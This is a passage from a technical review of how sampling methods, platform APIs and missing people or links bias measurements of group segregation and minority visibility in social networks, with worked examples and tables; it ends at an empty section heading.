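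The Metropolis–Hastings walks were accurate but inefficient, making 2.26 million visits to only 957,000 different users, whereas the plain random walks reached 2.19 million. Gjoka and colleagues found the reweighted walk more efficient, but publicly released the Metropolis–Hastings sample because other researchers could use it without knowing about the weights.

The bias also affects attributes that seem unrelated to degree. Facebook gave each user a number before they added any friends, yet the random walks and breadth-first crawls found too many low numbers, because people with low numbers had joined earlier and had more friends on average. The same bias would make any group that joined a platform early look too large.

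Reweighting does not correct for a walk staying in one part of the network. One Metropolis–Hastings walk overstated the share of users in the New York network by about 100%, but the average over all 28 walks was close to correct. Gjoka and colleagues therefore ran formal checks before trusting a sample, comparing the first 10% of a walk with its last 50% and comparing the walks with each other. They also discarded the first 6,000 visits of each walk. They checked regional membership as well as degree, since a walk can settle on the right average degree while still stuck in one region.

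For a study of two groups, group membership is the attribute to check for convergence, which homophily slows. In the constructed network, a walker at a member of A stays in A with probability $6/7$, and a walker at a member of B moves to A with probability $1/2$. The difference, 0.36, is the correlation between the groups of successive visits, and it equals the assortativity coefficient $r$. If all members of a group have the same proportion of neighbors in A, a walk needs about $(1+r)/(1-r)$ times as many steps to estimate a group's share of visits as precisely as independent draws would. That is about twice as many at $r=0.36$ and 19 times as many at $r=0.9$.

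### Samplers and the visibility of a minority

Wagner, Singer and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes*, tested whether samples preserve the minority's share of the top-k nodes. They used the growing-network model of Karimi, Génois and colleagues to simulate networks of 10,000 nodes, mostly with a 20% minority, in which each new node makes 10 links. They then applied random node, random link, two-step snowball and random walk sampling. At each step, the random walk had a 0.15 probability of jumping to a random node. For each setting, they generated 10 networks, drew 10 samples from each and averaged the 100 results.

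They defined the bias as the minority's share of the 100 best-connected nodes in the full network minus its share of the 100 best-connected nodes in the sample. A second measure compares how highly each group's members rank in the sample with how highly they rank in the full network.

At $h=0.25$, where people prefer to link to the other group (heterophily), the minority held nearly 80% of the top 100 in the full network but about 40% in a 10% node sample. Node and snowball samples both understated the minority's visibility in heterophilic networks, and the error grew as the groups became more unequal in size. Every sampler was most accurate when links did not depend on group ($h=0.5$), and errors were larger under heterophily than under homophily.

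The random walk was the most accurate method overall, and its results hardly depended on homophily or group size. It collects most of the hubs, so the best-connected people in its sample are largely the same as in the full network. A 10% node sample contains only about 10 of the full network's 100 best-connected people.

The snowball's failure is harder to reconcile with the result of Kurant and colleagues that snowballs and random walks initially have the same bias. Their result assumes that links are random apart from degrees, but here links also depend on group. In the extreme case $h=0$, people link only across groups. If a snowball starts from a majority member with ten contacts, all ten belong to the minority, and all of their contacts belong to the majority. Until the procedure needs a new starting point, the minority can fill at most ten of the sample's top 100 places, however dominant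 it is in the full network.

Wagner and colleagues also fitted a linear regression for each sampler and each measure, using 3,200 samples. For the top-k bias, the term combining group-size difference with strength of preference (how far $h$ is from 0.5) had a coefficient of 0.58 for node samples and 1.79 for snowball samples, both statistically significant. It was 0.14 for the random walk and 0.35 for link samples, neither significant. They conclude that the walk and link sampling are robust to these factors. The evidence is weaker for link sampling, since its coefficient is more than half that for node sampling. The regressions explain only 14% to 15% of the variation in the bias for every method except the snowball, for which they explain 43%.

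They then tested the samplers on two real networks. Pokec, a Slovak social network, has 1.14 million users with a known age, and they treated the oldest 18.8%, those over 31, as the minority. All four samplers preserved the minority's visibility well, and the walk was the most accurate, as the simulations suggested for strongly homophilic networks. About 92% of Pokec's links join users of the same age group, compared with about 69.5% if links ignored age ($0.812^2+0.188^2$). Wagner and colleagues instead use 81.3% for random links, which is roughly the majority's population share, so their comparison understates Pokec's homophily.

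The other network, described earlier, records sexual contacts among 16,730 people in Brazil. Sex workers, the minority, were highly visible in the top 100 even in small samples. Node samples understated their importance the most, and link samples were the most accurate. These results are consistent with the simulations, though two networks can't confirm a general rule.

### How much of the drop is due to the size of the list

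The fall from nearly 80% to about 40% is weaker evidence against node sampling than it looks, because Wagner and colleagues kept the list at 100 places while the sample shrank to 1,000 people. They therefore compared the top 1% of the full network with the top 10% of the sample, and a minority's share usually changes along a ranking even when nobody is missing. They make a similar point when they note that longer lists have larger errors because the size of the network is constant.

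The model's growth equations can be used to estimate how much this matters. With a 20% minority and $h=0.25$, they predict that the minority makes up about 86% of the top 1% of the full network, somewhat above the simulated figure, but only about 50% of the top 10%. If each person keeps each contact with probability 0.1, the minority's predicted share of the top 10% falls to about 41%, which closely matches the experiment. So roughly 30 points of the 40-point difference come from comparing different parts of the ranking, and about 10 come from sampling.

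Those 10 points are a real loss. The average person in a 10% node sample has two recorded contacts, and about four are enough to reach the sample's top 10%. Majority members, who outnumber the minority four to one, often reach four by luck even when their degrees are ordinary. Luck matters less at the very top. By the same calculation, the minority makes up 84% of the sample's top 1%, almost the same as in the full network. But the top 1% of a sample of 1,000 is only ten people, so a single sample could easily be 10 points off in either direction.

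A list of fixed length is still the right test in some cases. If a health agency has funds to recruit exactly 100 people and treats a 10% node sample as the whole town, the minority will get about 40 places instead of 80. A comparison meant to estimate how unequal the town's network is should instead use the same percentage of each ranking.

*Representation, ranking and bias of minorities in sampling attributed networks* (Antunes, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison using a similar model with 30,000 nodes, a 30% minority, and samples of 10% and 20% of the nodes. In heterophilic networks where newcomers from both groups made two links each, node samples still understated the minority's share of the top ranks. The direction of the effect in Wagner and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't depend on the fixed list. Link samples overstated the minority's share, because the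 hubs were mostly minority members and their many links made them more likely to be sampled.

When both groups were equally homophilic and made the same number of links, the bias was close to zero for both samplers. It could also change sign. In heterophilic networks where minority newcomers made ten links each and majority newcomers made two, node samples could overstate the minority's share of the very top of the ranking, while link samples understated it. A researcher who doesn't know how active and how homophilic each group is therefore can't tell whether a sampled ranking overstates or understates the minority's share.

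The earlier *Attribute Network Models, Stochastic Approximation, and Network Sampling and Ranking Algorithms* (Antunes, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) provides the theory behind these results. It derives the degrees and PageRank scores that such networks approach as they grow. If each newcomer makes one link, the bias of a node sample then follows from the two groups' degree distributions, where each person's recorded degree counts a random subset of their real links. The estimate above uses the same reasoning.

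### Rankings and averages need different samples

The random walk did best in Wagner and colleagues' tests of rankings, but on Facebook it gave the worst unweighted estimate of the average number of friends, 338 instead of 94. Both results occur because the walk picks people in proportion to their degree. It catches the hubs that fill a top-k list, but its sample represents ordinary people poorly until the researcher reweights it. Without reweighting, a walk in the worked example would overstate the smaller group's population share by a factor of 2.5, along with the prevalence of any other trait that is common among well-connected people.

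Unlike a walk, a random node sample gives the right group shares and average age or income without any weights, but a sample of 10% of the people misses 90% of the hubs. A researcher can use the unweighted data from a single walk to find the most connected people, and reweight the same data to estimate averages.

Neither method reliably measures access to information, which depends on whole paths through the network. Gjoka and colleagues stress that even a perfectly uniform sample of users does not reproduce global properties such as the distances between people. A breadth-first crawl contains every path within the region it has covered, so Kurant and colleagues consider it useful for studying paths. But that region is usually denser than the rest of the network, so its members look closer together than people typically are. Crawls confined to one region of a site also lose the links that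 leave it. Gjoka and colleagues suggest this as a reason why Wilson and colleagues, whose 2008 Facebook crawl stopped at regional borders, found a weaker tendency for popular users to befriend each other (an assortativity of 0.17, compared with 0.23 in Gjoka and colleagues' data).

### Searching for a small minority

Sometimes a sample is meant to find members of a group that a random sample would mostly miss. Antunes and colleagues (2024) simulated a directed network of 100,000 nodes in which 5.2% belonged to a minority. New majority nodes linked without regard to group, but new minority nodes linked almost only to other minority nodes. Picking a node at random found a minority member 5.2% of the time. Picking a random neighbour of a random node raised this to 11.0%, and following three outgoing links from a random node raised it to 19.1%. Such a walk finds more minority members because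 it can enter the minority from anywhere but rarely leaves it.

The minority members the walk reached in three steps were on average in the top 0.3% of the whole network by degree, while those found by random picks were on average in the top 46%. A study of discrimination or mental health that recruited this way would hear from the minority's best-connected members. The walk's advantage over random picks in finding minority members shrinks in more complex networks. In a network with a 12.4% minority where majority newcomers made two links each, the best walk found minority members 23.4% of the time, about twice the rate of random picks.

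Researchers who study hidden populations such as drug users often use respondent-driven sampling, in which each participant recruits a few contacts, usually about three. The researchers then correct for degree, assuming that participants recruit at random from their contacts. In the simulations in *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations based on respondent-driven sampling*, the gender homophily of the sample averaged 1.00 times that of the full network when participants recruited without regard to gender. The ratio averaged 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.23, when they preferred to recruit their own gender. The average error is modest, but a single sample could greatly overstate homophily or somewhat understate it.

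### Samples as training data

A sampled network can also be used to train a classifier that guesses people's missing attributes from their contacts. Espín-Noboa, Karimi and colleagues tested this on 330 simulated networks of 2,000 nodes in *Explaining classification performance and bias via network structure and sampling technique*. They trained the classifier on the group labels and links of a sample, then used it to infer everyone else's group. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

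In heterophilic networks ($h=0.2$), the average score was about 0.97 with every sampler. In homophilic networks ($h=0.8$), it was about 0.76, dropping from 0.85 with equal groups to 0.67 with a 10% minority. With every sampler, the classifier's errors usually fell more heavily on the minority as it shrank. This imbalance was slight in heterophilic networks and larger in homophilic networks and in networks where links did not depend on group.

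Again, the most accurate estimates and the best classification came from different samplers. Espín-Noboa and colleagues estimated the groups' sizes and mixing rates most accurately from random walks that started from a small set of people and stopped when they returned to it. But the classifier scored highest when trained on the best-connected people, averaging about 0.91, compared with 0.81 when trained on random people. The best-connected people give the classifier many links to learn from, but they are a skewed sample of both groups, so a team that trains on them shouldn't reuse the same sample to report how large or how segregated the groups are.

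## Data supplied through platform interfaces

Many studies of Twitter and TikTok collect data through an application programming interface (API) rather than by crawling. An API lets outside programs request data from a platform. The researcher sends a query, such as a hashtag or a list of accounts, and the platform's software selects which matching records to return. Platforms rarely document this selection fully, so researchers have had to infer how it works by comparing the returned records with more complete data.

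### Queries, caps and links

Most of this work concerns Twitter, now called X. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) describes the main types of API that Twitter offered. The Sample API sent out 1% or 10% of all tweets as users posted them. The Filter API sent out new tweets that matched chosen keywords or accounts, search APIs retrieved older tweets, and another API returned an account's followers and the accounts it followed.

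Researchers who start from tweets usually build the links from retweets or mentions. If they collect the tweets with a keyword query, the network leaves out people who discuss the topic without using the keyword, as well as links between people who talk to each other only about other things.

The Filter API had a cap as well. When the matching tweets exceeded about 1% of all tweets, Twitter dropped some of them. Suppose it kept each tweet with probability $\rho$, regardless of who wrote it. If one user retweeted another $w$ times, the link between them survives with probability

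$$1-(1-\rho)^w.$$

At $\rho=0.53$, 53% of links with a single retweet remain in the data, compared with 98% of those with five. Random loss therefore removes weak ties far more often than strong ones, as a message threshold does. If within-group friends in the constructed network retweeted each other three times and cross-group friends only once, the cross-group share of recorded links would fall from 22% to about 14%, and the mixing odds ratio would rise from 6 to about 17.

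### Twitter samples compared with fuller data

Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, compared Twitter's free filtered feed, the Streaming API, with the Firehose, an expensive feed of every public tweet. From 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012, they collected tweets about Syria from both, using the same hashtags, map area and user account. The free feed returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. The free feed's coverage averaged 43.5% a day and fell when more people tweeted about Syria.

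They then built retweet networks from both feeds.

| Retweet network | Firehose | Streaming API | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, average day | 6,590 | 2,466 | 37% |
| Links, average day | 10,173 | 3,667 | 36% |
| Users, all 28 days | 73,719 | 30,894 | 42% |
| Links, all 28 days | 204,022 | 76,750 | 38% |
| People retweeting the most-retweeted user, all 28 days | 2,956 | 1,252 | 42% |

On an average day, the free feed correctly identified about 4 of the 10 users retweeted by the most people, and 53 of the top 100. Pooling all 28 days raised the top-100 figure to 73 but left the top-10 figure at 4. Random losses probably wouldn't change the pooled top 10 this much, because keeping a random 42% of nearly 3,000 retweeters would leave a count that varies by only about 27 people either way. More likely, some users lost a larger share of their retweets than others, perhaps because people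 retweeted them on busy days. The hashtag results also suggest uneven losses. Random samples of the Firehose identified the top hashtags well, but the free feed of the same size did not, and on some days its ranking ran opposite to the true one.

*When is it Biased? (2014)* found that the 1% Sample API acts like a random sample of the Firehose and proposed using it to spot periods when the filtered feed is biased. The sample is a poor source of links, though, because it keeps only 1% of links based on a single retweet and about 5% of those based on five.

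Morstatter and colleagues also compared tweets by continent, which comes close to testing whether coverage depends on group. The Firehose contained 2,720 tweets with a location outside the map area they had requested. The free feed included 48% of those from North America, 34% of those from Asia and 21% of those from Africa. They describe the two distributions as similar, but Africa's share fell from 5.7% in the Firehose to 3.1% in the free feed, which would matter considerably in a comparison of continents. The African figure comes from only 156 tweets, so a few busy days or accounts could explain it.

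### Central and peripheral users

*Assessing the Bias in Communication Networks Sampled from Twitter* (González-Bailón, Wang and colleagues, 2012) compares two free samples of tweets about Spanish protests in May 2012, because the researchers had no access to the Firehose, Twitter's full stream of public tweets. The search API sample used 4 hashtags and contained 272,944 tweets, while the streaming API sample used 70 hashtags and contained 1,026,291. The best-connected users had similar centrality scores in both samples, but the smaller sample understated the centrality of many others.

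The bias was measured against 1,000 random samples of the larger network, each with as many users as the smaller network and the links among them. The smaller network of mentions concentrated its links on a few users more than any of the random samples did, and it had a denser core. The retweet network showed a smaller bias. These results indicate that the search API over-represents central users and misses much of the periphery, where most users are.

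The test doesn't show that Twitter's software favoured central users. The smaller mention network had 31% of the larger one's users. A random set of that many users would keep only about 9% of the links, or 67,000, while the real sample had 200,000. But any sample of messages, even a random one, is more likely to include users who post often, so it will look more centralised than a random set of people. The two samples also used different hashtags, although the two most common hashtags appeared in about three quarters of the messages.

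*Variation across Scales* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) compares tweets collected under Twitter's rate cap with a nearly complete set. In October 2019, one program tracked 25 keywords from research on cyberbullying, while eight others divided the keywords and languages among themselves so that they almost never hit the cap, by then 50 tweets a second. The single program captured 53% of the tweets but 74% of the users, because a user disappears only if Twitter drops all of their tweets.

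The missing users came mostly from outside the core of the retweet network, the part where a chain of retweets leads from every user to every other. Only 2.2% of core users were missing, compared with 19% to 38% of users in the other parts. About a quarter of the core users remained in the data but no longer belonged to the core, because the sample lacked some of the retweets that put them there.

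The share of tweets that got through also depended on the time of day, ranging from 41% in the busiest hour to 78% in the quietest. It varied within each second too, and one account rose from 50th to 15th among the most active users because it mostly tweeted in the part of the second when more tweets got through. Twitter reported how many tweets it had dropped, so Wu and colleagues could estimate the rate at each moment and correct the users' counts. The correction raised the rank correlation with the true top 100 from 0.73 to 0.85.

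A limit on a data feed can exclude more of one group's tweets than another's if the groups tweet at different times of day. In a second dataset, of tweets that linked to YouTube videos, the single program collected 89.0% of tweets in Japanese and Korean and 92.9% of those in other languages. People in Japan and Korea tweet most in the evening, when the feed was most often over its limit, and coverage of their tweets fell to 80.9% during those hours.

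### What this does to group comparisons

A sample that over-represents central users tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose half of group A's members tweet five times and half tweet once, while only a fifth of group B's members tweet five times and the rest tweet once. The averages are 3 tweets for A and 1.8 for B, a gap of 40%. If the API keeps each tweet with probability 0.53, the data will include 98% of the frequent tweeters but only 53% of the others. Among the users who appear in the data, the averages are about 2.1 and 1.5 collected tweets, a gap of 27%.

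The sample also distorts a test of the top ranks. B has 4 of the 44 frequent tweeters, or 9%, and the sample preserves that share. But B's share of users in the dataset falls from 20% to 17%, because a larger proportion of its members are quiet. A researcher who uses the dataset's group sizes as the benchmark finds a shortfall of 8 percentage points instead of 11. If B were the more active group, its advantage would shrink in the same way. Taking group sizes from a census or survey would correct the benchmark but not the averages.

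The top-k minority share is less predictable when missing tweets also change the order of the hubs, as they did in the Syrian data. If a group's tweets go missing more often, as those in Japanese and Korean did, its members rank lower. Morstatter, González-Bailón, Wu and their respective colleagues did not compute a minority's share of the top ranks in both a sample and the fuller data, so the size of this effect on real API data has not been measured. In *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks*, Stamm, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2020) cite the over-representation of central users as a reason for their study, but they tested its effect on minority rankings by simulation.

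### Deleted, suspended and private accounts

Researchers who used a search API saw Twitter as it stood on the day they collected the data. Pfeffer and colleagues studied what this leaves out, using the Academic API, which let researchers search all tweets back to 2006 and returned nearly all that were still public. They had a record of 165,267 tweets from 2011 to 2014, taken from the live 10% feed, which implies about 1.65 million in all. When they searched for the same material in March 2022, they found 799,033, so roughly half were no longer available. Of the tweets in their old record that the search did not return, 73% no longer existed, 27% belonged to accounts that their owners had made private, and only 0.5% were still public.

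Losses are fastest at the start. About 6% of tweets disappeared within a day and 11% within ten days. For tweets at least a month old, the fraction still available after $t$ days followed

$$f(t)=0.40\,e^{-0.0017t}+0.46,$$

which gives 84% after a month and 67% after a year. The curve never falls below 46%, but Pfeffer and colleagues warn that it can't anticipate events such as a mass departure of users.

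A deleted or suspended account removes a node and every link attached to it, including other people's retweets of its posts. In one study, Twitter had suspended Donald Trump's account when the researchers collected their data, so one of the network's largest hubs was missing along with all the retweets that pointed to it. The researchers add that a study of online abuse may end up measuring how well Twitter removes abuse. They did not test whether some groups delete or protect their accounts more often than others.

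Follower lists have the same problem, because they show only the followers an account has on the day of collection. A list collected in 2022 includes links from 2015 only if they lasted until then. The data table in *The Great Data Standoff (2025)* indicates that TikTok's API also provides the usernames of an account's followers but not its past follower counts.

### TikTok's Research API

TikTok launched its Research API in 2023 for approved researchers in the United States and Europe. It excludes creators who are under 18 or in Canada, so researchers cannot use it to study influence among minors. Researchers can make 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos or comments.

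*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) tested the API's coverage with about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 videos. After repeating requests and checking the website, the researchers concluded that about one in eight of all the videos was public but unavailable through the API. Many of these were advertisements or came from Canada, but the researchers could not explain why about 15,000 were missing.

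Some of the missing accounts are hubs. In a second test, ten videos were requested from each of 339 creators whose videos TikTok was recommending in Germany. All ten were available for 69% of the creators and none for five creators, who included the newspaper *The Sun*, with 30 million followers, and Barstool Sports, with 47 million. In the Twitter results, by contrast, the core survived and the periphery went missing. If a network built from videos or comments lacks five of the biggest accounts, every account ranked below them moves up, and the minority share of a short top-k list can rise or fall. The tests covered videos, so they don't show whether the follower lists of these accounts are missing too.

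A cap on comments removes the largest share of links from hubs. The API returns at most 1,000 comments per video, so a network that links commenters to creators could keep every link for a video with 300 comments but at most 2% of them for a video with 50,000. The most popular creators then appear much closer to the average than they are, and the data understate the lead of any group that dominates the top ranks.

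The collection method can also change which TikTok creators enter a dataset. In August 2025, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026), in *WhichTok?*, sent the same hashtags and keywords to the Research API and to Apify, a commercial tool that copies what the website displays. The two sets of videos had no measurable overlap. Apify returned a few popular videos spread over several years, while the API returned many little-watched ones, often from a short recent period. For the hashtag #fyp, the API's results sometimes covered only eight minutes. Small samples from a huge pool rarely overlap, so the difference in popularity is more concerning than the lack of overlap. A network of creators built from Apify's results would consist mostly of hubs, while one built from the API's results would consist mostly of ordinary accounts. Jeon and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell which is closer to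 the truth without TikTok's full data.

*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API (2024)* reports that the API delivered at most 65% of the videos requested each month. TikTok's documentation attributes such shortfalls to private and deleted videos, so the shortfall gives a rough idea of how much content is no longer available.

### Research access in late 2026

Twitter withdrew free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The main legal route to platform data is now Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to services with more than 45 million users in the EU. The EU has designated about 25 such services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a write-up of a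 talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them. The Irish regulator handles many of these cases because most of the large platforms are based in Ireland. The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalised recommendation histories as an example of the data researchers can request through a regulator. Such data could show which friend suggestions a platform made and how it ranked them. The rules for vetted access date from July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

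The first route has also been slow. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists tight quotas, restrictive eligibility rules and the blocking of scraping among the failures. It adds that the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research and from forbidding scraping by contract.

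In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which includes free access to public data through its API (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). X has six months to carry out the plan, so free access may not arrive until January 2027. The board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). The US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

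The law covers only research on "systemic risks" in the EU. Weller's talk included discrimination and harm to minorities among these risks, so a study of whether friend suggestions isolate a minority in Europe would probably qualify, while a study of friendship among Americans probably wouldn't.

### What old Twitter datasets are still good for

Teams that saved complete networks in the 2010s can still use them to describe Twitter at that time, or to test how a fairness measure responds when they remove further nodes and links. Checking these networks against the platform is much harder. Researchers usually shared only tweet IDs, and others had to look up each one through an API to recover its text and author. Even with free access, someone who looked up decade-old IDs in 2022 would have recovered only about half of the tweets. Twitter's terms also required researchers to delete stored tweets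 that users had deleted, so a team that complied may no longer have the data behind its published results.

If X restores free access, researchers could test the new API against tweets they collect live, much as Pfeffer and colleagues did. They could not recover follower lists from 2012 or the links of accounts that have since disappeared. For an audit like that of Morstatter and colleagues, they would also need a complete feed for comparison, or would have to build one through split collection, as Wu and colleagues did.

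## Missing people and missing links that depend on group

Crawls, APIs and surveys can all omit more of one group than of another. They may leave out people, or links between people who are in the dataset. These two kinds of omission distort the measures described earlier in different ways.

### Missing people

Let $a$ be the coverage of group A, the probability that one of its members appears in the dataset, and $b$ the coverage of group B. Suppose that within each group it is a matter of chance who goes missing. A link appears only if both of its ends do, so the expected link counts are

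$$L'_{AA}=a^2L_{AA},\qquad L'_{AB}=ab\,L_{AB},\qquad L'_{BB}=b^2L_{BB}.$$

The cross-group share generally changes when $a$ and $b$ differ. The mixing odds ratio does not, because the coverages cancel:

$$\frac{4\,a^2L_{AA}\,b^2L_{BB}}{(ab\,L_{AB})^2}=\frac{4\,L_{AA}L_{BB}}{L_{AB}^2}.$$

Zhang and Vucetic looked up information science graduates on LinkedIn, where 55% of the men and 39% of the women had a profile. If having a profile did not depend on whom people knew, LinkedIn could contain at most 30% of the ties between two men, 21% of the ties between a man and a woman, and 15% of the ties between two women.

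Suppose that everyone in group A of the constructed network appears in the dataset, but each member of B has a 50% chance of appearing. On average, the dataset keeps all 600 friendships within A, 100 of the 200 between the groups, and 25 of the 100 within B. The cross-group share falls from 22.2% to 13.8%. The random-mixing benchmark also falls, from about 32% to 20%, because the dataset has 80 members of A and 10 of B. A researcher who uses the dataset's own group sizes would therefore still find about 69% of the expected cross-group links, as in the full network. A researcher who compares 13.8% with a benchmark from census figures would greatly overstate the segregation.

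When half of group B is missing from the data, mean degree makes A look better connected than B, although B is better connected in the full network. A member of B has 10 friends in each group, so each remaining member loses 5 of 20 friends. A member of A has only 2.5 friends in B and loses 1.25 of 17.5. Mean degree falls to 15 for B and 16.25 for A. The more friends a group's members have within the group, the more its mean degree falls when some of them are missing.

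The odds ratio stays the same only if the missing members of B are typical of their group. They might instead account for 150 of the 200 cross-group friendships, perhaps because people with many friends outside the group use a different platform. The record would then have 600 links within A, 50 between the groups and 25 within B, and the odds ratio would rise from 6 to 24.

### Missing links

Now suppose that everyone appears, but the dataset retains a within-group link with probability $p$ and a cross-group link with probability $q$. The odds ratio is multiplied by

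$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^2.$$

If the two groups have different within-group rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the factor is $p_Ap_B/q^2$. Missing people are the special case $p_A=a^2$, $p_B=b^2$ and $q=ab$, for which the factor is 1. If both people and links are missing, each link count is multiplied by both its coverage factor and its retention factor.

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the constructed network keeps 540, 100 and 90 links on average. The table compares this network with the one in which half of B is missing. The last row assumes that links are distributed at random within each category, and the PageRank row assumes that members of a group have the same mixing pattern.

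| | Complete record | Half of B missing | Cross-group links lost more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links within A, between groups, within B | 600, 200, 100 | 600, 100, 25 | 540, 100, 90 |
| B's share of people | 20% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Cross-group share | 22.2% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| Mean degree, A and B | 17.5 and 20 | 16.25 and 15 | 14.75 and 14 |
| Assortativity $r$ | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted $r$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
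| Mixing odds ratio | 6 | 6 | 19.4 |
| B's PageRank share | 21.7% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| B's places in the top 10 | about 4 | about 0.5 | about 1 |

The two errors produce almost the same cross-group share, and both reverse the gap in mean degree. But missing people lower $r$ and missing links raise it, so one team could report mild segregation and another strong segregation in the same population. Researchers can't tell from $r$ which error occurred, because they don't know its true value. No measure in the table is robust to both errors. The odds ratio and the adjusted $r$ are robust to missing people, but the odds ratio more than triples when cross-group links are missing.

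In both cases, B's PageRank share drops from just above its share of the people in the dataset to just below it. The top of the ranking changes far more, and group B would go from holding twice its proportional share of top-10 places to holding about half its proportional share, although its mean degree is only 5 to 8% below A's. Comparing group sizes with a census would reveal the missing people, but it would show nothing wrong if the dataset lacked only links.

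### Simulated errors and the minority's rank

Neuhäuser, Stamm and colleagues (2021) tested such losses on larger networks in *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks*, the published version of the preprint by Stamm and colleagues. They treat a network as the true one, delete links according to a rule, and compare the minority's share of the 100 best-connected nodes before and after. Each link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is kept with probability $P_{ij}$, an entry of the matrix $P$, independently of the other links. Shen and colleagues write this probability as $1-\beta$. As a baseline, Neuhäuser and colleagues give every link the same probability of being kept.

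In their four attribute-based errors, $P_{ij}$ depends only on the groups of the two people. Each error type has one category of links that survive with probability $\rho$, while all other links survive with probability 0.9. That category is links between the groups for between-group errors, links inside either group for within-group errors, links that involve a minority member for minority errors, and links that involve a majority member for majority errors. Survey respondents could produce between-group errors by under-reporting friends in a group that their own group looks down on.

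Applying these rules to the constructed network with $\rho=0.5$ shows how differently they act.

| Error | Retention within A, between groups, within B | Cross-group share | Mean degree, A and B | Mixing odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 22.2% | 17.5 and 20 | 6 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 22.2% | 8.75 and 10 | 6 |
| Between-group | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 13.7% | 14.75 and 14 | 19.4 |
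| Within-group | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 34.0% | 9.75 and 14 | 1.9 |
| Minority | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 14.5% | 14.75 and 10 | 10.8 |
| Majority | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 20.4% | 8.75 and 14 | 10.8 |

Minority and majority errors raise the odds ratio by the same factor, $0.9/\rho$, but move the gap in mean degree in opposite directions. Losing links that involve the majority makes the minority look both more segregated and better connected.

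The other four errors ignore group and depend only on a link's position in the network. Neuhäuser and colleagues reason that people are more likely to remember a friend whom they see often, and that friends who see each other often tend to share friends. In what they call Jaccard noise, the retention probability is therefore

$$P_{ij}=\left(\frac{|N_i\cap N_j|}{|N_i\cup N_j|}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $N_i$ is the set containing person $i$ and all of $i$'s contacts, and a larger $\alpha$ removes more links. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends with 10 friends each, 4 of them shared. Their sets have 6 people in common (the 4 shared friends, Ana and Ben) and 16 in total, so at $\alpha=1$ the link survives with probability $6/16=37.5\%$. If Ben has 100 friends instead, the sets cover 106 people and the probability is below 6%. The rule therefore mostly deletes links between ordinary people and hubs.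 Inverse Jaccard noise uses 1 minus the same fraction and deletes links inside tight clusters.

Under centrality noise, a link between two people is more likely to be kept the higher their degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$, since respondents may be keener to mention a popular friend. The probability of keeping it is $D_{ij}^\alpha$, where $D_{ij}$ is $\log d_i+\log d_j$ rescaled to run from 0 for the least-connected linked pair to 1 for the best-connected pair. For example, if the least-connected pair have 5 links each and the best-connected pair have 500 each, $D_{ij}$ is 0.5 for a link between two people with 50 each, and also for a link between someone with 5 and someone with 500. The inverse version uses $1-D_{ij}$ instead.

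An error that ignores group, such as Jaccard noise, can still affect groups differently. In the constructed network, two friends in group B share about 6 other friends on average, while other pairs of friends share about 3. At $\alpha=1$, Jaccard noise would keep roughly 24% of the links within B, 16% of those within A and 15% of those between the groups. The odds ratio would rise from 6 to between 10 and 11.

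Neuhäuser and colleagues applied all eight errors to networks generated with the growth model of Karimi and colleagues. Each network had 10,000 nodes, a 10% minority and five links per new node. They generated 10 networks for each setting. One sentence in the article mistakenly describes low values of $h$ as homophilic, but they are heterophilic under the article's own definition.

Uniform loss left the minority's share of the top 100 unchanged. In heterophilic networks ($h$ of 0.1 or 0.25), the minority was heavily over-represented because of its many cross-group links. Even fairly weak errors that mainly delete those links reduced its share, while errors that delete within-group links increased it. When links did not depend on group ($h=0.5$), between-group and minority errors pushed the minority's share of the top 100 below its 10% share of the population, and within-group and majority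 errors pushed it above 10%.

In homophilic networks ($h$ of 0.75 or 0.9), the minority stayed under-represented in the top 100 under almost every error, and its representation rose only when the majority lost most of its links. But the top 100 is an insensitive test here, because the minority has few places to lose. At $h=0.9$, the model's growth equations give minority members about 7.5 links on average and majority members about 10.3. With between-group errors at $\rho=0.5$, the averages fall to about 5.4 and 9.1, so the minority's measured shortfall widens from 27% to 40%. A study of average connections would therefore overstate the gap even if the top of the ranking barely changed.

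The structure-based errors followed the same pattern. Jaccard noise acted like a between-group error in heterophilic networks, where most links between ordinary nodes and hubs cross groups, and like a within-group error in homophilic ones. Centrality noise deleted many links, but mostly ones between poorly connected people, so it had less effect on the top 100. The two inverse errors deleted few links and changed little, partly because inverse Jaccard noise deletes links within tight clusters and the model produces none.

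### The same errors in real networks

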